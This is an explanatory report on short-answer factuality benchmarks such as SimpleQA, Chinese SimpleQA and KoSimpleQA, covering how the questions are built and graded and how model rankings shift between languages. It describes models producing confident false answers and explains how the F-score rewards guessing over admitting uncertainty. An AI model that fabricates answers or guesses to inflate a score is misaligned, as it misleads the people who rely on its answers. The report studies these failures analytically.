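# Short-answer factuality tests beyond English and general knowledge

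## What does a short-answer factuality test measure?

A short-answer factuality test measures how often a language model gets facts right by asking it brief questions, each with one checkable answer. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text and then produces its own, including fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. The test counts these and, unlike an ordinary quiz score, also counts how often the model declines to answer.

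The best-known of these tests is SimpleQA, an English test of general knowledge that OpenAI released in October 2024. Other groups have since written similar tests in Chinese, Korean and other languages, and for expert fields such as medicine and law. A hospital in Seoul that chooses a model by its English score is assuming that the model will perform similarly in Korean and on medical questions. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends partly on what the English score measures.

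### How SimpleQA works

A long answer is hard to check because it may contain dozens of separate claims. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, avoided this problem by asking only questions whose whole answer is a name, a date, a number or something equally brief. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The drawback, they acknowledge, is that nobody knows whether a model that does well on such questions also gets its facts right over several paragraphs.

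OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write the questions for SimpleQA (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). Each question had to have a single indisputable answer. Writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with different training dates could be compared fairly. The writer linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed.

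That left 4,326 questions. A third person answered a random 1,000 of them. Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions are faulty. One question, for example, has two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The questions are hard by design. While drafting a question, each question writer saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. GPT-4o's 38% is therefore a score on questions that people picked because models like it got them wrong, not an estimate of how often it is right in general.

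Models take the test closed-book, answering from what they learned in training without a search engine or supplied documents. A second language model, the LLM judge, compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst and contradicts nothing is *correct*. A response that names Virgil van Dijk is *incorrect*, and so is one that names both men, even if it adds that it is not totally sure. "I don't know" counts as *not attempted*, and so does a suggestion to look the match up online. Wei and colleagues did no formal study of their judge, a version of ChatGPT, but they read 300 of its grades and disagreed with two.

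### The corrected version

For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reviewed the SimpleQA questions and found many problems. For example, 119 questions asked when a Colombian municipality was founded, and about a third of all the answers were dates. The team kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates and questions whose sources are on websites that restrict AI crawlers, balanced the topics and answer types, and dropped or repaired questions on which the sources conflict. This cleaning made the test easier, because models can rarely get a faulty question right except by luck. The team therefore also discarded questions that all the leading models could answer. The final set has 1,000 questions, and average scores on it are almost the same as on the original.

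They also changed the grading. Reference answers to numerical questions now include an accepted range. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the answer is 8,282 and the judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect, so the boundary between a wrong answer and an abstention depends partly on the judge's instructions.

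When Haas and colleagues ran the new set in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.3% correct. Scores have climbed a long way since. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December of that year. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test itself, now has higher figures still: Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gives that model 74% and puts the best score of any model at 94%. These are percentages of correct answers, and since August 2026 Epoch AI has told models to guess, so they are not quite on the same footing as Google's. Some of the rise may also be an artefact. The original questions have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page records a suspicion that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, met them in training. Even so, for the strongest models the English test is getting close to its ceiling. (With search switched on it was there already: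 Haas and colleagues found near-perfect scores, which is why they recommend the test only for closed-book use.)

### From three grades to one score

Write *c*, *i* and *n* for the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and does not attempt. The abstention rate is *n* and the incorrect rate is *i*. The hallucination rate is

i / (i + n)

or, in words, the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

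The incorrect rate and the hallucination rate are easy to confuse, and they can lie very far apart. Take a model that gets 95% of questions right and answers the other 5% wrongly. Its incorrect rate is 5% and its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never once declined. (Definitions also vary. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of expert knowledge, use a fourth grade for partly correct answers and add those to the denominator.)

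The simplest score is *c* alone, the percentage correct, and most tests of language models use something like it. But under this score, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. Suppose a model has narrowed a date down to five equally likely years. It scores a fifth of a point on average if it guesses and nothing if it declines to answer. Guessing gives a better expected score however small the model's chance of being right, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the grading in the most influential evaluations and finds only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of tests including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which all regularly appear in announcements of new models.

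SimpleQA's own headline figure is an attempt to do better. It starts from *correct given attempted*,

c / (c + i)

which is the share of a model's actual answers that are right. On its own this would be easy to game, since a model could answer the single question it was surest of and score 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore combine it with the plain percentage correct. They take the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure, and call the result the F-score. Worked through, it comes to

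F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

In this formula, a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention, so declining to answer scores better than answering wrongly, but only slightly. Wei and colleagues show that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. They credit the computer scientist Adam Kalai with pointing out this loophole.

The threshold is lower than that. The formula gives the same result with numbers of questions in place of shares. Turning one abstention into an attempt then adds 1 to the denominator whether the guess is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. A guess therefore raises the score on average if its chance of being right exceeds *half the model's current F-score*. For a model with an F-score of 40%, that means any guess with a better than one-in-five chance. This threshold falls with the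 F-score, so weak models have the most to gain from guessing when they don't know the answer.

A score without this loophole subtracts something for every wrong answer. If a correct answer is worth one point, an abstention nothing and a wrong answer costs *p* points, the average score is

c − p × i

and a guess pays only when its chance of being right is above p / (1 + p). The choice of *p* says how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is, and that depends on the use. With *p* = 9 a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would have had a positive total at that setting. With *p* = 1 the threshold is 50% and the formula shrinks to *c* − *i*, the net score, which Jackson and colleagues adopted for AA-Omniscience. Setting *p* = 0 brings back the plain percentage correct.

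Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have earned it fourth place among the 36 models in their first round. Such a model would be useless, but they regard the case as rare in practice, and no model they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

### One pair of models, two rankings

Published results show how much the choice of score matters. In July 2026, *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural knowledge in eleven languages, reported results for 21 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rates and net scores below are calculated from those results.

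| Measure (%) | Formula | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | c | 55.1 | 39.5 |
| Not attempted (abstention rate) | n | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Incorrect | i | 43.2 | 21.7 |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + n) | 96.2 | 35.9 |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + i) | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | 55.6 | 49.0 |
| Net score (in points) | c − i | 11.9 | 17.8 |

GPT-5.5 leads clearly on the percentage correct and on the F-score, which Chen and colleagues use to rank models. Claude Opus 4.7 leads on the net score. Both rankings are valid, and which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Over 1,000 questions, GPT-5.5 would give 156 more right answers than Claude and 215 more wrong ones, so the two models tie when the penalty *p* is about 0.73 of a point. GPT-5.5 is the better choice if the penalty is smaller, and Claude is if it is larger. The appropriate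 penalty is presumably close to zero for a pub quiz and well above one for drug doses. At *p* = 9, both models score far below zero.

### What a model knows, and what it does when it does not know

The comparison also shows that a single score doesn't separate how many facts a model has learned and can produce from whether it declines or makes up answers to the remaining questions. As early as 2024, the small models Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had nearly identical F-scores on SimpleQA, 8.2 and 8.6, and similarly few correct answers, 5.1% and 8.6%. The F-scores didn't reflect the large difference in their error rates. Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4o mini 90.5%.

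Knowledge is the harder of the two to infer from the grades, because a model may decline a question it could have answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 38.8% of the MSQA questions. If it had guessed on all of them and got about 40% right, it would have matched GPT-5.5's percentage correct. That rate seems high for questions it chose to avoid, since it was right on only 64.5% of those it answered. GPT-5.5 probably knows more of these facts, but by less than the 15.6-point gap in percentage correct suggests.

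Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has tried to remove the ambiguity by following every SimpleQA Verified question with a short instruction that describes the task as a guessing game without penalties. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With it, the average abstention rate across the models that Epoch AI re-tested fell from 15% to under 1%. Jackson and colleagues do the opposite and tell models to answer only if they are confident. An abstention rate therefore depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

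To decline the right questions, a model needs confidence that at least roughly tracks its accuracy. Researchers call this match calibration, and Wei and colleagues measured it in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were right more often, though their accuracy was well below the stated figure. Second, they asked a model the same question 100 times. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, how often an answer came up roughly matched how often such answers were right. So the models of 2024 gave a usable signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, at least in English. Finding out whether the signal is as good in Persian, or on questions of law, requires separate measurement.

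Separating knowledge from behaviour also changes what it would mean for English rates to "carry over", because a model's hallucination rate can stay the same while its share of wrong answers rises. Suppose a model answers 70% of English general-knowledge questions correctly and 15% wrongly, and declines the other 15%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it gets wrong, is 50%. On a harder subject, it answers only 40% correctly but still splits the rest evenly between wrong answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is unchanged, but wrong answers and abstentions have each doubled to 30%. Keeping wrong answers at 15% would take much more than consistent behaviour, because the model would have to decline a larger share of the remaining questions wherever its accuracy is lower.

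### Native and translated questions

A test in another language can use translated or native questions, and the two kinds measure different things. Translated questions are first written in a different language, usually English, while native questions are written in the language of the test from sources in that language. Chen and colleagues favor native questions, arguing that translation preserves the English-speaking world's choice of what is worth asking. For example, one SimpleQA question is about the date a Carrie Underwood album went gold in the United States. Translated into Thai, it is still about American country music, and a Thai user has little reason to care whether the model gets it right.

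This is a fair objection to using translated tests to measure local knowledge, meaning facts documented mainly in one language or country, but it is a weaker objection to translation in general. Translating a question changes the language and keeps the fact the same, so if a model answers correctly in English and wrongly in Thai, either the language contributed to the error or the translation is faulty. A question originally written in Thai changes both the language and the fact. Tests of medicine or law in English change the facts and keep the language the same.

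Native questions better indicate how a model will serve Korean users. But a model that fails one may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it from an English page and be unable to produce it in Korean. The native score alone doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

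## What did the Chinese version of SimpleQA show?

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released SimpleQA, He, Li and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba published *Chinese SimpleQA*, a similar test with 3,000 native Chinese questions. China already had large tests of knowledge, such as C-Eval and CMMLU, but they were multiple-choice, and a model can recognise the right answer in a list without being able to produce it. For the conference version of *Chinese SimpleQA*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) turned 300 C-Eval questions into open-ended ones to measure how much the format matters. Qwen-Max, one of Alibaba's own models, fell from 85% correct to 67%, and the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B fell from 48% to 19%.

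### How Alibaba built the test

OpenAI hired people to write its questions, but the Alibaba team used GPT-4o. They collected passages from sources such as Wikipedia, threw out the uninformative ones and had GPT-4o turn the rest into 10,000 question-answer pairs. The rules for a good question were close to SimpleQA's. For example, "In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne?" was not acceptable because this Ming emperor took the throne twice, in 1435 and 1457.

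The team then removed 3,690 of the 10,000 pairs because four strong models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus) all answered them correctly. They removed another 2,840 through automated checks, in which GPT-4o looked for questions that broke the rules and compared each answer with Google and Bing results. The team dropped any pair that the search results contradicted.

Two annotators independently looked up the answer to each remaining question and had to cite at least two web pages. Either could reject the question, and a third settled disagreements about the answer. The team kept a question only if the annotators' final answer matched the model's, which left about 3,000.

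The conference version describes the difficulty filter differently, with five models instead of four and the filter placed after the automated checks. Two small models, DeepSeek-7B and Baichuan2-7B, replace GLM-4-Plus. Both versions give the same number of removed questions. The earlier account seems more plausible, since a filter that also required two weak models to answer correctly would probably have removed fewer questions.

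The final set covers six topics, divided into 99 subtopics. Only 323 of the questions, about 11%, belong to the Chinese Culture topic, which includes traditional medicine, opera and calligraphy. Many of the others are about the rest of the world, such as who made the bull sculpture on Wall Street or which country the city of Tlaxcala is in. Some questions outside the Chinese Culture topic are also about China, such as one on the company behind the cartoon *Pleasant Goat and Big Big Wolf*. The test is therefore mostly general knowledge in Chinese, with a smaller share of local knowledge spread across topics.

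### The results of 2024

Chinese SimpleQA tested 41 models. OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 63.8% correct, followed by Doubao-pro-32k, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, with 61.9% and GPT-4o with 59.3%. Developers have long since replaced all three models, so the results are mainly of interest for their patterns.

Comparing scores on the two tests reveals little about whether models know more in Chinese or in English, because the Chinese questions are much easier. GPT-4o mini got 37.6% right on the Chinese test and 8.6% on SimpleQA, but it is unlikely to know four times as much in Chinese.

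The scores also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-4o graded the responses, and He and colleagues regraded six of the models with four Qwen models of different sizes. The six models ranked in the same order every time, but Doubao-lite-4k's score ranged from 36 to 50 depending on which Qwen model graded it. It is safer to compare models on the same questions with the same judge, and the results by topic allow many such comparisons.

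| F-score by topic | o1-preview | Doubao-pro-32k | GLM-4-Plus | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.9 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 53.5 |
| Chinese Culture | 45.7 | 61.8 | 56.5 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 28.7 |
| Humanities | 69.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 61.3 |
| Engineering and technology | 72.4 | 69.0 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Natural Science | 72.3 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
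| Society | 73.5 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Life, Art and Culture | 65.0 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 42.2 |

On Chinese Culture, the five best models all came from Chinese developers. Doubao-pro-32k beat o1-preview by 16 points and GPT-4o by 22. With 323 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so gaps this large are not due to chance. The difficulty filter widened them somewhat, however, by removing questions that every model got right. InternLM2.5-20B, a fairly small Chinese model, scored 32.0 on this topic against 28.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it trailed Claude by more than 20 points overall.

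All of these questions are in Chinese, so a model that scores 72 on the engineering questions can evidently read the language and answer in it. The more likely reason the same model scores only 46 on Chinese Culture is that it has not learned the facts, or has not learned them well enough to produce them. Models from Chinese developers do not always have this local knowledge. The Chinese model Baichuan3-turbo, for example, scored 32.3 on Chinese Culture, below GPT-4o.

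He and colleagues describe o1-preview as having a significant advantage in the science topics. It leads in both engineering and natural science, but Doubao-pro-32k is only 3.4 and 1.9 points behind, respectively. Its leads over Doubao are larger in Society and in Life, Art and Culture, at about nine points each. Comparisons of single subtopics are even less reliable. In medicine, o1-preview scored 84 and Doubao 72, but the subtopic has only 30 questions, so the difference is three or four questions.

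Scores also varied with the type of answer. He and colleagues found that o1-preview had an F-score of about 75 when the answer was a person, 62 when it was a date and about 60 when it was a number. Three other models they examined were also weaker on dates and numbers than on people, places and organisations. A test with more dates will therefore tend to be harder, whatever its language.

### Rankings in English and Chinese

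He et al. compared how twelve models ranked on SimpleQA and the Chinese test. o1-preview was first on both. Doubao-pro-32k rose from 12th in English to 2nd in Chinese, while GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th. The other three Chinese models also moved up: GLM-4-Plus from 6th to 3rd, Qwen-Max from 7th to 5th, and Yi-Large from 10th to 7th. All four Chinese models overtook GPT-4, accounting for four of the six places it lost.

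The rank correlation between the English and Chinese results, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.31, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubao accounts for much of the disagreement, and without it the correlation rises to 0.61. In 2024 the English ranking was a moderately good guide to the Chinese one for most of these models, but a very poor one for Doubao. Neither correlation is precise, because there are only twelve models.

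Ranks also don't show how close the scores are. GPT-4o mini was 9th on SimpleQA, where OpenAI measured its F-score at 8.6. The models ranked below it probably had single-digit scores too, so tiny differences could have decided their order. This makes small changes in rank near the bottom weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect the evidence from Doubao, because reshuffling among models with single-digit scores wouldn't explain its F-score of 65.3 on the Chinese test.

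The Chinese Culture topic cannot fully explain Doubao's rise, because Doubao still scores higher than GPT-4o without it. Averaged over the other five topics, weighted by number of questions, o1-preview scores 70.3, Doubao 65.6, GPT-4o 62.2 and GLM-4-Plus 61.4, which puts GLM-4-Plus just behind GPT-4o instead of ahead of it. Perhaps Doubao is better at producing general knowledge in Chinese than in English, or perhaps the other topics contain enough Chinese subject matter to help it. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the two tests differ in their questions as well as their language.

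### Do smaller models decline more often?

He and colleagues write that small models usually have higher abstention rates than large ones. They cite o1-mini, which declined 20.6% of the questions against 12.2% for o1-preview, and InternLM2.5-1.8B, which declined 31.1% against 7.7% for the 20B version. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

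Their full results don't support the generalisation. Ten model families had a smaller and a larger version of the same generation. The smallest model declined more often than the largest in five of them (o1, Doubao, Qwen2.5, InternLM2.5 and Mixtral) and less often in the other five (GPT-4o, Yi-1.5, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek and Baichuan2). In the second group, for example, GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% of the questions and GPT-4o 1.4%, while Yi-1.5-6B declined 2.8% and Yi-1.5-34B 5.8%. Results were also mixed in *ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a related Alibaba test with questions about pictures, where o1-mini declined more often than o1-preview but GPT-4o mini declined exactly as often as GPT-4o.

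A small model that declines more questions than a large one isn't necessarily more cautious, because it also knows fewer of the answers. o1-mini failed to give the right answer to 60.5% of the questions and o1-preview to 36.2%, but each declined about a third of those and answered the rest wrongly, which gives both a hallucination rate of about 66%. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models also have similar hallucination rates, at 84% and 86%.

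### Search and post-training

Knowledge gaps shrink when a model can look things up. Chinese SimpleQA tested seven models with Google results supplied alongside each question. GPT-4o's F-score rose from 59.7 to 81.8, and that of Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from 17.3 to 72.5. The gap between them fell from 42.4 points to 9.3. Every model with search, including the smallest, scored higher than GPT-4o without it. Search also cut the share of questions that Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly from 71% to about 21%.

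The way the team built the test makes search look better than it otherwise might. They had used Google and Bing to check the answers and deleted pairs that the results contradicted, so Google tends to return the right answer to the remaining questions, which may not be true of the questions people ask in practice. This selection may also help explain a surprising result in the conference version, where He and colleagues repeated the experiment with Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and got slightly lower F-scores than with Google. They attributed the drop to noisier search results. It was only 0.3 points for GPT-4o but 4.3 for Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that the small model was worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

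In another experiment, He and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nine of the ten scored lower afterwards. The researchers call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability as a side effect of making a model behave as its developers want.

The size of the loss varied widely. Baichuan2-7B fell from 26.3 to 14.0 and Baichuan2-13B from 30.3 to 21.8, while DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.4 points and InternLM2.5-7B gained 0.4. The effect was modest for most of the ten models, with a median fall of 3.3 points.

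Learned caution might explain part of the drop in F-score after post-training, but it explains only a little of the drop for the smaller Baichuan2 model. A model that starts saying "I don't know" gives up some lucky guesses, and the two Baichuan2 models declined to answer unusually often, 21.8% and 24.9% of the time. The smaller one got 16% of the questions it attempted right. If it had answered every question at that accuracy, its F-score would have been 16.0, still 10 points below the version without post-training.

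Another problem with the comparison is that the models were prompted differently. He and colleagues showed the earlier versions a few sample questions with answers before each test question, but used the ordinary chat format for the finished models. The samples may have helped the earlier versions by showing what kind of answer was wanted. The finished models often did worse under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't isolate post-training as the cause.

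### Scores since 2024

Model developers now report the Chinese test alongside the English one. The most useful comparison is in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for which the Chinese company DeepSeek ran its own new models and five competitors on both tests. For models with several reasoning settings, the table gives the score from DeepSeek's main comparison, except for V4-Flash, where it gives the score at the highest setting.

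| Correct (%) | Developer | Chinese SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 84.4 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.9 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 76.4 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 75.9 | 36.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 75.0 | 38.1 |

All seven score well above 63.8%, the top score in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering from memory, also beats the 78.4% that GPT-4o got in 2024 with Google results. As with SimpleQA, some of the progress may be spurious because the questions have been public since 2024.

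Chinese models still do better against the American models in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails Gemini by 17.7 points in English but by 1.5 in Chinese. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are at least seven points behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in English but nearly level with them in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, is 11 points behind GPT-5.4 in English but two points ahead in Chinese, so anyone using the English test to choose between those two models for Chinese users would be misled.

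Still, the English order is a better guide to the Chinese order here than the rank changes of 2024 might suggest. Without V4-Flash, the other six models rank in almost the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Including V4-Flash lowers the correlation to 0.57. As with Doubao in 2024, the agreement depends heavily on whether the comparison includes one Chinese model.

These figures count only correct answers, so they don't show how often a model declined to answer. Epoch AI found that some Claude models declined many questions on the English test, so Claude Opus 4.6 may be able to answer more than 76.4% of the Chinese questions correctly. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself and has an interest in its own models looking good.

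Models trained to reason at length also score higher when they reason more before answering. DeepSeek's V4-Pro goes from 75.8% correct on Chinese SimpleQA without reasoning to 84.4% in its highest setting, and from 45.0% to 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified. Two published scores for the same model may differ by several points because of the reasoning setting alone. Reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so the gain presumably comes from finding facts that a quick answer misses and from rejecting wrong candidates. Prompting made little difference in 2024, when He and colleagues told four Qwen models to recall relevant knowledge first or to think step by step. Their F-scores moved by little more than two points in either direction.

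Chinese SimpleQA still separates some of the best models, but not all of them. With 3,000 questions, a score around 76% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are clearly ahead of the rest, but the gap between them is too small to say with confidence which is better. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are all within 1.8 points of one another, too close to rank reliably. The scores of the seven models span 10.9 points on Chinese SimpleQA, compared with 41.5 on SimpleQA Verified.

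The difference between the two DeepSeek models suggests why. Without reasoning, V4-Flash gets about half as many questions right as V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified (23.1% against 45.0%) but nearly as many on Chinese SimpleQA (71.5% against 75.8%). *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the larger model's lead to its greater capacity to retain knowledge. Apparently most of the facts in the Chinese test are common enough that the smaller model retained them too, so only the remaining questions separate the two models' scores.

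The test still leaves some room to compare less capable models. Wizwand's *Chinese Language Understanding on C-SimpleQA*, a page on a site that collects published results, lists scores for six models without post-training. As of February 2026, they ranged from 61.5 for MiMo-V2 Flash to 77.6 for Kimi K2. These figures are second-hand, but a 16-point spread is wide enough for the test to remain useful to developers comparing models before post-training.

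## What do tests written for Korean, Swedish, Arabic and Persian show?

Of six tests in these four languages, only the Korean one follows SimpleQA's format closely, with separate grades for correct, incorrect and not attempted. The other five (one Swedish, two Arabic and two Persian) also test brief facts, but they treat "I don't know" differently, so their scores are less informative about abstention. They are still relevant to whether models from local developers answer more local questions correctly, a question the Chinese results raised.

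### Korean

GPT-4o wrote the questions for Chinese SimpleQA, but *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) returned to human writers. The team, from the South Korean internet company Naver and Seoul National University, used two crowdsourcing companies, which each hired two to four writers. The writers had to ask about Korean life, link to reliable sources and avoid user-written sites such as NamuWiki. One question asks which South Korean university was the first to connect to the internet (Seoul National University), and another asks what year the soju brand Sunyang came out (2023). As with SimpleQA, the answers had to be settled by the end of 2023, and at least one of four strong models had to get each question wrong. Each company's writers checked the other's questions, and then the researchers reviewed the rest. Of 1,501 questions, 938 remained.

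GPT-4o graded the responses under a stricter rule for abstentions than SimpleQA's, which counted an abstention as incorrect if it gave a made-up reason. For example, when asked who was the first non-Italian to win the International Puccini Award, one model answered that there were no clear records. This counted as incorrect because there are clear records that the soprano Sumi Jo was the winner.

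Ko and colleagues tested 21 openly downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters. They left out the large commercial models, so the scores don't show how well the best systems do in Korean. The table shows how the largest model in each family scored on the Korean test, an English translation of it and the original SimpleQA. The first, third, fourth and last models come from Korean developers.

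| Model (%) | Korean test: correct | Korean test: not attempted | Translated: correct | Translated: not attempted | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 44.9 | 2.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 28.3 | 0.0 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Kanana 1.5-8B | 27.7 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | 17.2 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
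| Llama 3.1-70B | 15.6 | 0.2 | 27.2 | 40.5 | 12.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.5 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| VARCO-8B | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 11.7 |

The top-scoring model, HCX SEED-14B, is Naver's own. Some Korean models outperform much larger multilingual ones. HCX SEED-14B got twice as many questions right as Llama 3.1-70B, which is five times its size, and the 2.1B version of Kanana (14.6%) beat Qwen 3-32B. Ko and colleagues write that Korean models do this consistently, but VARCO-8B scored 5.3%, the same as the 8B versions of Llama and Qwen, and EXAONE 4.0-32B only matched the 12B version of Google's Gemma. Gemma 3-27B came second, 3.3 points behind HCX SEED-14B, and with 938 questions, each of those two scores has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers suspect that the better Korean models were trained on more Korean text. That seems likely, but developers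 rarely publish the make-up of their training data.

Among these seven models, the English ranking does not predict the Korean one. HCX SEED-14B ranks last on SimpleQA and first on the Korean test, while Llama 3.1-70B falls from first to fifth. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is −0.43, but with seven models this is not clearly different from zero. HCX SEED ranks last in English partly because it often declined to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, it got 6.3% right, the third-highest share of the seven.

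Abstention rates carry over from English to Korean even less well. Llama 3.1-70B declined 65.3% of the SimpleQA questions and 0.2% of the Korean ones, and its hallucination rate rose from 25% to nearly 100%. HCX SEED's hallucination rate rose from 37% to 91%. The other five models seldom declined on either test, so the English rates are misleading for the two models that often declined in English. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because the researchers graded the SimpleQA responses with OpenAI's original, more lenient instructions.

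### The same Korean questions in English

To test whether the change in behaviour came from the language or the subject matter, Ko and colleagues machine-translated the Korean questions into English and had a person check the result. Llama declined 40.5% of the questions in English and 0.2% in Korean, while HCX SEED declined 44.9% in English and 6.1% in Korean. So language alone can make a model that almost never declines do so very often. Llama's abstention rate in English had a standard deviation of about ten points across the three runs, but this is small next to the gap between the languages.

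The share of correct answers also changed, but not in the same direction for every model. HCX SEED's share fell by nearly three-quarters when the questions were in English. Llama's rose from 15.6% to 27.2%, even though it now declined to answer two questions in five. Llama had evidently learned many of these Korean facts but could not produce them in Korean, so missing local knowledge doesn't fully explain its low rank on the Korean test. Gemma 3-27B scored about the same in both languages and almost never declined to answer in either.

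Llama's stated confidence also matched its accuracy much better in English than in Korean. The researchers asked for a confidence figure with each answer, grouped answers with similar figures, and compared the stated confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average gap for Llama was 71 points in Korean and 30 in English. For HCX SEED, it was above 60 in both languages. Many models gave figures close to 100% even for wrong answers.

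### What reasoning changed

Some of the models can reason at length before they answer. Ko and colleagues compared three of them with and without reasoning, in both languages.

| Model and language (%) | Correct: without reasoning | Correct: with reasoning | Not attempted: without | Not attempted: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B, Korean | 31.6 | 34.0 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| HCX SEED-14B, English | 8.5 | 15.3 | 44.9 | 0.6 |
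| Qwen 3-32B, Korean | 10.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3-32B, English | 14.5 | 14.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B, Korean | 17.2 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B, English | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Both models gained more from reasoning in their weaker language, which is English for HCX SEED and Korean for Qwen. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has learned but has trouble producing in its weaker language.

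HCX SEED is poor evidence for this. It correctly answered 15.4% of the English questions it attempted, both with and without reasoning. It gave more right answers with reasoning because it almost stopped declining to answer, and its incorrect rate rose from 46.7% to 84.1%. The questions it had declined without reasoning were presumably harder than average, so reasoning may have helped a little. But the model did far worse with reasoning under any scoring that penalises wrong answers as heavily as it rewards right ones.

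The Qwen models provide better evidence, since their abstention rates hardly changed. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions gained 2.0 to 3.0 points in Korean and at most 1.0 in English. The 14B version's gap between the languages fell from 3.8 points to 1.3. EXAONE barely benefited in either language, which Ko and colleagues attribute to differences in how developers train models to reason.

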